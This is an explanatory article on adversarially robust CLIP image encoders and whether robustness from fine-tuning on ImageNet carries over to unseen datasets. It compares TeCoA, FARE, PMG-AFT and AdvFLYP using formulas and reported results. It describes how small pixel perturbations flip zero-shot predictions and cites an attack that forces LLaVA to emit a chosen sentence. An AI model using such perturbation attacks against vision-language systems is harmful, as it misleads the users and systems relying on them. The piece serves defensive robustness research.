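# Does the adversarial robustness of image encoders carry over to datasets they were not trained on?

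## Robust image encoders and zero-shot classification

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. Images with similar content should get similar vectors, so that other software can sort, search or describe the images using only their vectors. The best-known image encoder is part of CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP also has a text encoder, and OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and matching text get similar vectors.

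Very small, calculated changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image encoder produce a vector that would suit a quite different picture. Larger systems that reuse the encoder unchanged have the same weakness. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two models that answer questions about images and use CLIP's original image encoder.

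A robust image encoder has been trained further to resist adversarial changes to images. This training usually uses a single dataset, most often ImageNet, which holds more than 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. People then use the encoder on other kinds of images, and researchers have to measure on each dataset whether it is still robust.

### How CLIP classifies without training on the dataset

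An ordinary image classifier has a fixed set of outputs, one for each class in its training data, but CLIP does not. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They trained CLIP's image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs within a large batch and lower the similarity of all the false ones.

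Classification reuses that ability. The user takes the class names of a dataset and writes each into a short text, the prompt, such as "A photo of a pear". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, which gives one vector per class. The image encoder turns the image into a vector too. The prediction is the class whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). With $f(x)$ for the vector of image $x$ and $g(t_k)$ for the vector of the prompt for class $k$, the predicted class is

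$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

This is zero-shot classification. No image from the dataset goes into building the classifier, only the names of its classes.

The wording of the prompts affects zero-shot accuracy, partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" means a dog. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 different prompts per class. A comparison of two image encoders therefore has to use the same prompts for both.

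The rest of this section uses an example with invented numbers. A fruit dataset has three classes, and the image to classify is a photograph of a pear.

| Prompt | Similarity to the unaltered photo | Similarity to the perturbed photo |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of an apple | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| A photo of a pear | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| A photo of a quince | 0.21 | 0.22 |

For the unaltered photo, CLIP correctly picks "pear", which has the highest similarity by only 0.03. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100, before converting them into probabilities, so a very small difference in angle can produce a confident answer. At a factor of 100, the probabilities are about 95% for pear, 5% for apple and almost nothing for quince.

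### Perturbations, the radius and two kinds of accuracy

The last column of the table shows the same photograph after an attack. The pear still looks like a pear, but "apple" now has the highest similarity, and the classifier gives "apple" a probability of 99% with the same factor of 100.

The attacker added an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image's pixels chosen to make the classifier err. Random noise of the same size would rarely cause an error. An attacker with access to the network can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value lowers the network's score for the correct answer, then change all the values in the harmful direction at once.

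The radius ε limits how far an attacker may change each pixel value. Computers usually store a pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value go up or down by at most two steps. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has about 150,000 such values, and the attacker may change all of them by that much. Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations at 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and those at 4/255 as something a user could notice when paying close attention.

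Two scores follow. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack at a stated radius. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, the ideal version of robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

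where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum makes the test strict: an image counts only if no allowed perturbation at all leads to an error. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 fruit photographs right and an attack can spoil 50 of those, clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 30%. Nobody can try every allowed perturbation, so in practice researchers run a search and count the images on which it fails. A weak search gives a score that is too high.

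### The original CLIP starts from about zero

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked a large version of the original CLIP, which had no robust training, on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. Its clean accuracy averaged 73.1% on the 13. At a radius of 2/255, its robust accuracy was 0.0% on every dataset except a collection of sketches, where it was 0.1%. One of the 13 consists of tissue images in two classes, where random guessing would score about 50%, so the attack leads the classifier to a wrong answer almost every time rather than just reducing it to guessing.

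The newest measurements also show very low robust accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that a smaller version of CLIP averaged 65.60% clean accuracy on 16 datasets but 0.35% robust accuracy at 2/255, with at most 0.63% on any one dataset. At half that radius, 1/255, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still reports a drop in average accuracy over 14 datasets from 62.03% to 0.05% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the original CLIP classified about 15% of images correctly under a simpler ten-step attack at the same radius, compared with 0.43% under AutoAttack.

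The original CLIP scores close to 0% under a strong attack at 2/255, so if a robust encoder scores 40% on some dataset under the same attack, practically all of the 40 points come from the later training.

### Adversarial training

The usual way to produce a robust network is to train it on perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form:

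$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the training images $x$ and their labels $y$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training images.

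In practice, training alternates between perturbing images and updating the network's weights. For each batch, the program adjusts a perturbation of each image over a few steps to raise the loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. It computes new perturbations for the next batch because the old ones were fitted to the earlier weights. If the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations of an image were low, none of them could do much harm, which is why Mądry and colleagues speak of a guarantee, but the search only approximates that maximum. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, reached 46% robust accuracy against their strongest attack.

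The procedure is called adversarial fine-tuning when it is applied to an existing encoder. For CLIP, it normally changes only the image encoder, so the prompts keep the same vectors. The dataset that supplies the images, $\mathcal{D}$ in the formula, is called the source dataset.

The formula averages only over images from the source dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If the training used only ImageNet, even a perfect solution would not guarantee robustness on satellite images.

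There is still some reason to hope, and a short piece of algebra that Cui and colleagues use in analysing training methods makes it visible. Scale all vectors to length one, and write $r$ for the image's vector and $s_i$ and $s_j$ for the vectors of two class prompts. The lead of class $i$ over class $j$ is $(s_i - s_j)\cdot r$. If something shifts the image's vector by $\Delta r$, the lead changes by

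$$(s_i - s_j)\cdot \Delta r.$$

In the fruit example, pear led apple by 0.03, and the attack changed that lead by −0.08. If training prevents any allowed perturbation from shifting the vector far in any direction, every pair of classes gains some protection, including pairs that were not considered during training. But training could also succeed on ImageNet by suppressing only the shifts that confuse one ImageNet class with another. An attacker could then still push a satellite image from one type of cropland to another, along a direction that training left unprotected. We cannot determine from the algebra alone which of these happens, or how much of each.

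### The origin of the question

Some researchers studied related problems before CLIP became the usual test case. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions work from 2019 on whether robustness extends to classes absent from training, such as a handwritten 7 shown to a classifier trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Others tested older zero-shot systems, which recognised a new class from a list of its attributes. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites an evaluation that described the robustness of these systems as immature.

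Mao, Geng and colleagues first asked the question in its present form in December 2022, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They asked whether a model like CLIP, adapted on a small set of training data, would be robust on tasks outside that set. They trained the model to match perturbed images to the text of each image's class, a method now known as TeCoA. Across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, they reported robust accuracy that was on average more than 31 percentage points higher than CLIP's.

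That average includes ImageNet, the usual source dataset, so it does not purely measure carry-over to new datasets. The perturbations were also very small. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original training used a radius of 1/255 and a two-step attack, and *Language-Driven Anchors* had already criticized the method as effective only against "extremely tiny" noise.

Xing and colleagues later trained an encoder with TeCoA on ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 1/255, then tested it with AutoAttack, a strong attack, on 14 datasets that did not include ImageNet. Its average robust accuracy at 1/255 was 32.17%, against 0.05% for the original CLIP, so the gain was not an artefact of counting the source dataset. The same method's average fell to 16.57% at 2/255 and 2.49% at 4/255. Robustness does carry over to other datasets, but robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the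 radius is also reported.

### What "unseen" can mean

In this field, an unseen dataset is a test dataset that was not used for adversarial fine-tuning. The term covers at least three situations, some harder than others.

The mildest shift is to new images of the same classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection process as closely as possible. A robust encoder trained on ImageNet could be tested on the new ImageNet set, which has different photographs of the classes it was trained on.

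Another kind of shift keeps the same classes but changes the setting of the objects or how they are rendered; *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives sketches versus real images as an example. Several variants of ImageNet test this kind of shift, among them ImageNet-S, made of sketches, and ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. In one comparison by Xing and colleagues, an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet had a robust accuracy of 39% on ImageNet, 25% on ImageNet-S and 10% on ObjectNet, all under a ten-step attack at 1/255. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 62% to 37% and 21%, so a good part of the drop in robust accuracy comes from images that are harder to classify even without an attack.

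A dataset with new classes, such as aircraft models or types of land seen from a satellite, also has new class names and therefore new prompt vectors, most of which had no role in the robust training. The directions protected by that training may be the wrong ones for these classes. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude new classes from OODRobustBench and test only changes in the images, so their results, however extensive, don't show whether robustness carries over to new classes.

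The term "zero-shot" blurs these distinctions. It used to refer to unseen categories, but Radford and colleagues deliberately widened it to unseen datasets. They also noted that a zero-shot test on a dataset like CIFAR-10 mostly measures how well CLIP handles a different kind of image, rather than a new task. Both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain many images of cats, ships and trucks. An average over 15 "zero-shot datasets" can give such a dataset the same weight as one of satellite images.

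An "unseen" dataset may still resemble CLIP's training data. The 400 million image-text pairs CLIP was trained on came from all over the internet and very probably included many kinds of cars, flowers and aircraft. OpenAI has not published the pairs, so outsiders cannot check a test dataset against them.

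## Choosing the training objective

Adversarial fine-tuning minimises a loss on perturbed images, and the choice of loss determines which changes to an image's vector the training suppresses. Most published comparisons involve three losses. TeCoA (2022) uses the class labels of the source dataset. FARE (2024) uses no labels and trains the encoder to keep each image's vector where the original CLIP put it. PMG-AFT (2024) uses TeCoA's loss plus two terms that discourage changes in the encoder's predictions.

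In the formulas below, $f$ is the image encoder being trained, $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP image encoder, and $g$ is the frozen text encoder.

### TeCoA: classify the perturbed image correctly

The name stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. With $t_k$ for the prompt of source class $k$, the encoder's probability for that class on image $x$ is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{\kappa\cos(f(x),\,g(t_k))}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))}},$$

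where $\kappa$ is CLIP's scaling factor for similarities (papers often leave it out of the formula). TeCoA's loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$, on the perturbed image:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_y(x+\delta).$$

In the fruit example, the attack cut the probability of "pear" from 95% to 0.7%, which raised the loss from 0.05 to 5.0.

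TeCoA's loss depends on an image's vector only through its similarities to the source dataset's prompts. Suppose that vectors had two coordinates, that the prompts for "pear" and "apple" differed only in the first, and that those for "wheat field" and "pasture" differed only in the second. A shift along the second coordinate could change a satellite image's predicted label from wheat field to pasture, but it would not change the loss on a fruit dataset, so training on fruit would not suppress it. ImageNet's 1,000 prompts differ in far more directions than the two fruit prompts do, so training on ImageNet gives other datasets some protection, though less than it gives ImageNet.

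Schlarmann and colleagues point to this dependence on a fixed set of class texts as the main reason TeCoA loses clean accuracy on other datasets. Their results for ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP's encoder, are consistent with this explanation. After TeCoA training on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet but fell from 73.1% to 60.0% on average across 13 unseen datasets. The allowed perturbations include zero, so a low worst-case loss implies a low loss on the unaltered image. TeCoA therefore also acts as ordinary supervised training on ImageNet's classes, which helps explain the rise in accuracy there.

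TeCoA also doesn't constrain the length of an image's vector. Its loss uses cosine similarity, which measures only direction, so the encoder could double or halve the length of any image's vector without changing the loss. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it does affect models such as LLaVA, which take in the vector without normalizing its length.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* tested directly what the training perturbations do, by attacking 10,000 ImageNet images with each method's own loss and measuring the results in CLIP's vector space. On unaltered images, the average similarity was 0.285 to the text of the class label and 0.313 to a machine-written caption of the whole picture. TeCoA's attack reduced the label similarity to 0.120 and the caption similarity to 0.203, while FARE's reduced them to 0.170 and 0.157. The paper concludes that TeCoA overfits to class labels.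 That is a little strong, since TeCoA's attack also reduced the caption similarity by about a third, but it did reduce the label similarity more, and FARE's attack affected the two more evenly.

### FARE: keep the vector where it was

FARE, introduced by Schlarmann and colleagues, stands for fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings. Its loss involves neither labels nor text:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

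The frozen original encoder computes a target vector from each clean training image. The attack then looks for the image perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector as far as possible from that target, measured by squared Euclidean distance. The weight update reduces this distance.

This one loss term covers both clean and perturbed images, since the zero perturbation is allowed. If the loss were near zero, the new encoder would give clean images almost the same vectors as the original CLIP, and no allowed perturbation would move those vectors much. Because the vectors keep their lengths as well as their directions, LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining.

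TeCoA moves the vectors much further than FARE does. On 500 unattacked ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original CLIP's vector was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, both trained at 4/255. An attack at the same radius raised these distances to 335.0 and 81.9, compared with 903.8 for the original CLIP. Most of TeCoA's displacement was therefore present before the attack. The measurement does not separate length from direction, so some of this displacement may be a change in length, which would not affect classification.

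#### What the theorem guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small movements of the vector can only cause small changes in similarity. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|f(x)\|_2}\right)\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2 .$$

The proof starts from the definition of cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one. The text vector is the same in both similarities, so they differ by at most the distance between the two scaled image vectors. If the unscaled image vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the distance between the scaled ones is at most $2d$ divided by the length of either unscaled vector. One $d$ accounts for the gap between the vectors and the other for the difference in their lengths.

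The bound holds for any text, including the names of aircraft or cropland classes that ImageNet does not contain. TeCoA has no equivalent bound. The theorem is stated only for clean images, but its proof works for any two vectors, so $f(x+\delta)$ can replace $f(x)$. FARE's loss on an image therefore limits how much an attack can change that image's similarity to any prompt.

The theorem does not guarantee that the distance is small. Training makes it small on ImageNet photographs, but it could be large on a tissue slide. The bound would still hold there, but it would be too loose to be useful. The bound also preserves the original CLIP's mistakes along with its correct answers.

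The theorem's bound is also loose. In the fruit example, pear led apple by 0.03. The two similarities can move in opposite directions, so the prediction is certain to hold only if each moves by less than 0.015. The bound guarantees this only when the distance is below 0.75% of the vector's length. The squared distance of 81.9 under attack corresponds to a distance of about 9, so the vector would have to be about 1,200 long, and CLIP's vectors are much shorter. The theorem explains why holding vectors in place should help with all classes at once, but it doesn't certify individual predictions at the distances FARE reaches.

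FARE's other weakness is that its loss penalizes shifts of the same length equally, whether they move an image's vector across a class boundary or somewhere harmless. Attacks on a zero-shot classifier try to push images across those boundaries, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* argues that training without text prepares an encoder poorly for them. On ImageNet, where TeCoA has the advantage of training with labels, a ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255 had a robust accuracy at 2/255 of 52.4% with FARE and 60.6% with TeCoA. Cui and colleagues try to correct this weakness in their 2026 method by limiting how far each image's vector drifts, based on how the original text encoder responds in the neighbourhood of that vector.

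### PMG-AFT: hold the predictions in place

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, kept TeCoA's loss and its attack and added two terms to the weight update. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities $P$ is from another set $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

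It is zero when the two sets are identical. With $p$ for the new encoder's probabilities over the source classes and $p^0$ for the original CLIP's, the full loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x+\delta)\;+\;\alpha\,D\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p^0(x+\delta)\big)\;+\;\beta\,D\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

The term with $\alpha$ keeps the new encoder close to the original CLIP, and the term with $\beta$ keeps the new encoder's output on the perturbed image close to its output on the clean one. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. In the fruit example, the second divergence is about 3.0 because the attack moved nearly all the probability from pear to apple.

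The term with $\alpha$ gives the perturbed image to the original CLIP, which is easy to fool. When training starts, the two encoders are identical, so the same perturbation fools both. Later perturbations are computed from the new encoder's updated weights, so they may do less harm to the original. FARE avoids the problem by taking its target from the clean image.

These terms carry more information than a label does. A label only identifies a photograph as a pear, whereas the original CLIP also gives "quince" a higher probability than "lorry", and the divergence penalises the loss of such relations. However, all the probabilities still refer to source classes. In the two-coordinate example, the shift from wheat to pasture changes none of the fruit probabilities, so PMG-AFT does not penalise it either.

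Wang and colleagues measured what each term contributes. They trained ViT-B/32, the smaller CLIP encoder, on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and averaged accuracy over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet. TeCoA's loss alone gave 46.99% clean accuracy and 26.96% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack at 1/255. Adding the term with $\alpha$ raised clean accuracy to 58.28%, close to the original CLIP's 59.98%, but raised robust accuracy only to 28.44%. Also adding the term with $\beta$ raised robust accuracy to 32.04% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.72%. So the tie to the original CLIP mostly preserves clean accuracy, and the tie between perturbed and clean outputs provides most of the additional robustness.

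These robust accuracies are too high, since even undefended CLIP scored 17.38% under the same attack. Under AutoAttack, undefended CLIP fell to 1.74%, TeCoA to 10.33% and PMG-AFT to 17.91%. The order of the methods did not change.

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, PMG-AFT beat TeCoA by 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 5.0 in robust accuracy, but others have found smaller gains. Xing and colleagues trained both methods on the full ImageNet in 2026 and found gains of 2.9 points in clean accuracy and 1.9 in robust accuracy, the latter averaged over three attacks at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* also uses ImageNet for training but tests at 4/255. It reports almost equal clean accuracy (43.1% for PMG-AFT, 43.3% for TeCoA) and a robust advantage of 1.8 points for PMG-AFT. Perhaps TeCoA overfits more on TinyImageNet, the narrower dataset Wang and colleagues used, giving PMG-AFT's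 additional loss terms more overfitting to reduce.

It is also unclear whether preserving predictions works better than preserving vectors. Wang and colleagues replaced the divergence with a distance between features from the network's second-to-last layer, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. With Euclidean distance, they fell to 38.32% and 22.90%, which is worse than plain TeCoA. Xing and colleagues added their own vector-level penalty to TeCoA, which slightly raised clean accuracy, from 51.35% to 52.31%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 32.17% to 32.94%. The prediction-level terms did better (54.25% and 33.89%), and using both kinds together gave no further gain. But when Xing and colleagues trained on image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet, the vector-level penalty was the one that preserved clean accuracy.

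### Training the whole encoder or only a prompt

A loss can also train a small addition to the input instead of the encoder. Visual prompting freezes all of CLIP's weights and learns either a pattern of numbers to add to the pixels of every image or a few extra tokens to feed to the network alongside the pieces of the image. In 2022, *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* compared this with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better than visual prompting when the loss included text, but worse when it did not.

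A likely reason is that fine-tuning without text can move the image vectors away from the text vectors they have to match, while frozen weights limit this drift. FARE limits it without text, by keeping the image vectors close to those of the original CLIP. The 2022 result therefore does not mean that fine-tuning always needs text.

When the loss uses text, fine-tuning does much better than visual prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyImageNet with prompts that combined learned pixels and tokens. TeCoA reached 28.50% clean accuracy and 18.27% robust accuracy under the ten-step attack with prompts, against 46.99% and 26.96% with fine-tuning. The original CLIP had 59.98% and 17.38% in the same test, so the prompts cut clean accuracy by about half and raised robust accuracy by less than one point. PMG-AFT's loss improved the prompts' results to 36.03% and 22.74%, still below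 TeCoA with fine-tuning. Prompts do train faster, at 364 seconds per epoch of TeCoA against 551 for fine-tuning, but that saving is hard to justify when the goal is robustness on unseen datasets.

### The training radius

The radius of the training perturbations can matter as much as the loss. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 with TeCoA and FARE at two radii each. They trained all four encoders for two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack. They then tested the encoders with two of AutoAttack's component attacks on up to 1,000 images per dataset and averaged the results over 13 unseen datasets.

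| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Doubling the training radius lowered clean accuracy by about six points for both methods. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 4.9 points for TeCoA and 11.9 for FARE. At the smaller test radius, FARE gained 2.8 points and TeCoA lost 1.3, so a larger training radius doesn't always give more robustness against small perturbations. When an encoder classifies fewer clean images correctly, fewer images can count toward its robust accuracy.

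On this encoder, FARE offers a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA. Because the training radius is a free choice, it makes more sense to compare encoders with similar clean accuracy than to compare methods at the same training radius, as is usually done. FARE trained at 4/255 has 61.1% clean accuracy and TeCoA trained at 2/255 has 60.0%, and FARE's robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher at a test radius of 2/255 and 5.4 points higher at 4/255. When both are trained at 2/255, FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher, but its robust accuracy at a test radius of 4/255 is 6.5 points lower.

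When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE encoders at 4/255, clean accuracy fell more for the smaller one, by 15.5 points for ViT-B/32 and 12.0 for ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32's clean accuracy fell from 64.1% to 60.5% when trained at 1/255, and to 48.6% at 4/255. Raising the training radius from 1/255 to 4/255 increased its robust accuracy from 20.1% to 33.7% under attacks at 2/255, and from 2.9% to 21.9% under attacks at 4/255. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that clean accuracy hardly changed on a sample of datasets over the same range of training radii. Their loss directly ties the model to the original CLIP's predictions, which may be part of the reason.

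The best training radius depends on the attack the user expects. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output a chosen sentence, using 150 attacks at radius 4/255 on each encoder. They succeeded 3.3% of the time with the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and 2.0% with the FARE encoder trained at the same radius, but never with an encoder trained at 4/255. When the attack radius was 2/255, all four encoders withstood every attack.

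### The disagreement over FARE

The studies agree closely on how far FARE leads TeCoA in clean accuracy on unseen datasets. The lead was 7.0 and 6.9 points in the two ViT-L/14 comparisons, 7.4 in Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-B/32 comparison, 7.0 in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* and 8.1 in Xing and colleagues' re-implementation.

Results for robust accuracy are mixed. FARE was 3.6 points ahead of TeCoA at 2/255 on ViT-L/14 after training at 4/255. In Xing and colleagues' test, it was almost 11 points behind. The most informative comparison is between their experiment and the one Schlarmann and colleagues ran on the same encoder, with the same source dataset and training radius.

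| | Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) | Xing and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
| Training radius | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| Steps in the training attack | 10 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Length of training | 2 epochs | until 10 epochs bring no improvement on TinyImageNet |
| Unseen datasets in the average | 13 | 14 |
| Clean accuracy, original CLIP | 64.1% | 62.03% |
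| Clean accuracy, FARE / TeCoA | 60.5% / 53.1% | 59.45% / 51.35% |
| Robust accuracy at 1/255, FARE / TeCoA | 38.0% / 38.2% | 22.08% / 33.00% |

Xing and colleagues average robust accuracy over three attacks. Under AutoAttack alone, it is 20.97% for FARE and 32.17% for TeCoA, so the choice of test attack does not explain the gap. The two studies' datasets overlap heavily but not fully, which could account for some of the five-point difference between their results for TeCoA, but their results for FARE differ by 16 points.

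The learning rate is unlikely to explain why Xing and colleagues' FARE encoder has high clean accuracy and low robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ViT-B/32 at 4/255 with the learning rate Xing and colleagues used and with a lower one. The higher rate reduced average clean accuracy from 48.6% to 44.4% and left robust accuracy at 2/255 almost unchanged (33.7% and 33.3%).

We would expect that pattern if the training perturbations were too weak, and two steps may be too few for FARE in particular. At the start of training, the new encoder equals the original, so FARE's loss at the unaltered image is exactly zero. Zero is also the minimum of the loss, so the slope there is zero and gives the attack no direction. The attack therefore has to start from a random perturbation, which strongly affects its first step. TeCoA's cross-entropy has a useful slope from the first step. FARE's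 attack may need more than two steps to find the directions in which the encoder is most sensitive, and ten give it time to do so. This is a conjecture. Schlarmann and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 10 in their tuning experiments, so those results don't show what happens with fewer.

The re-implementation could also use a different target. Schlarmann and colleagues measure the distance to the frozen original encoder's vector. Xing and colleagues describe measuring the distance to the clean image's embedding, but they don't say which encoder produces it.

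Even in Schlarmann and colleagues' own results, though, FARE is no more robust than TeCoA on the small encoder, ViT-B/32. The two are level at the training radius of 1/255, but FARE's robust accuracy falls faster beyond it, to 20.1% against TeCoA's 26.6% at 2/255 and to 2.9% against 9.6% at 4/255. FARE also falls faster on the ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 2/255 when the test radius doubles. FARE's advantage in clean accuracy is well established, but it has higher robust accuracy only on ViT-L/14 trained at 4/255. That case differs from the ViT-B/32 comparison in both model size and training radius. Training a TeCoA version of ViT-B/32 at 4/255 with the same settings would show which of the two matters. Training FARE versions at 1/255 with two and ten steps would test the conjecture about weak training attacks.

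## Choosing the training images and texts

The encoders compared so far learned their robustness almost entirely from ImageNet photographs, and TeCoA and PMG-AFT also used ImageNet's class names. If robustness transfers poorly to other datasets, the cause could be the photographs, the short class texts, or a loss that trains the encoder to sort images into a fixed list of classes. Xing and colleagues changed all three at once in 2026, and their side experiments partly separate their effects.

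### AdvFLYP: repeating CLIP's original training under attack

AdvFLYP stands for "adversarially finetune like you pretrain". CLIP's training pairs are not public, so Xing and colleagues used one million randomly chosen pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with accompanying texts. One million is slightly fewer than the number of images in ImageNet.

The loss is the one OpenAI used to train CLIP, applied to perturbed images. For a batch of $N$ images $x_i$ with texts $t_i$, write $s_{ij}=\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(t_j))$ for the similarity of perturbed image $i$ to text $j$. The contrastive loss is

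$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\kappa s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\kappa s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of matching text $i$ to its own image among all the images. There are no classes, and the wrong answers are the other texts or images in the batch.

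The second fraction also changes the attack, because the best perturbation of one image now depends on the other images, unlike in TeCoA. For example, a perturbation that makes a photograph of a wheat field resemble the caption of a pear also lowers the pear's score. The program therefore adjusts all 256 perturbations in a batch together, in two steps at a radius of 1/255, and then updates the image encoder to lower the same loss.

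A batch of web pairs may contain one text about a wheat field and another about a pasture. A shift that confuses the two then raises the loss, so training discourages it, whereas training on fruit names alone would not.

The text encoder stays frozen. When Xing and colleagues trained it as well, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 33.89% and clean accuracy fell from 55.84% to 53.81%. The attack changes only the images, so there is little to gain from changing the text embeddings, and the researchers suspect that training the text encoder distorts it unnecessarily.

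The full version adds two regularisers, terms that discourage large changes. The output-level regulariser is PMG-AFT's pair of divergences, computed over the texts in the batch instead of the source classes. The vector-level regulariser makes the same two comparisons between image vectors, after scaling them to length one. It compares the new encoder's vector for the perturbed image with its vector for the clean image, and with the original CLIP's vector for the perturbed image.

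Xing and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 with each method at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and averaged the results over 14 unseen datasets. The robust accuracies below are also averaged over three attacks.

| Training | Clean | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.00% | 17.71% | 4.09% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 34.87% | 18.31% | 4.00% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.61% | 20.07% | 5.87% |
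| AdvFLYP with both regularisers | 55.84% | 38.39% | 21.69% | 5.93% |

Plain AdvFLYP beats TeCoA in both clean and robust accuracy, although it is not trained on a classification task. It is only slightly ahead of PMG-AFT, but adding its own regularisers widens the lead. At an attack radius of 4/255, four times the training radius, all four encoders in the table lose most of their robustness, so better training data does not replace training at a larger radius.

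### Separating the images, the texts and the loss

One of the side experiments keeps ImageNet's images but replaces the class names with captions of at most 50 words, written by Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that takes images and writes text. Another experiment keeps the images and class names and changes only the loss. All the figures below are averages over the same 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

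| Images | Texts | Loss | Regularisers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | TeCoA | None | 32.17% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | None | 31.23% |
| ImageNet | Class names | TeCoA | Both | 33.88% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | Output-level | 33.33% |
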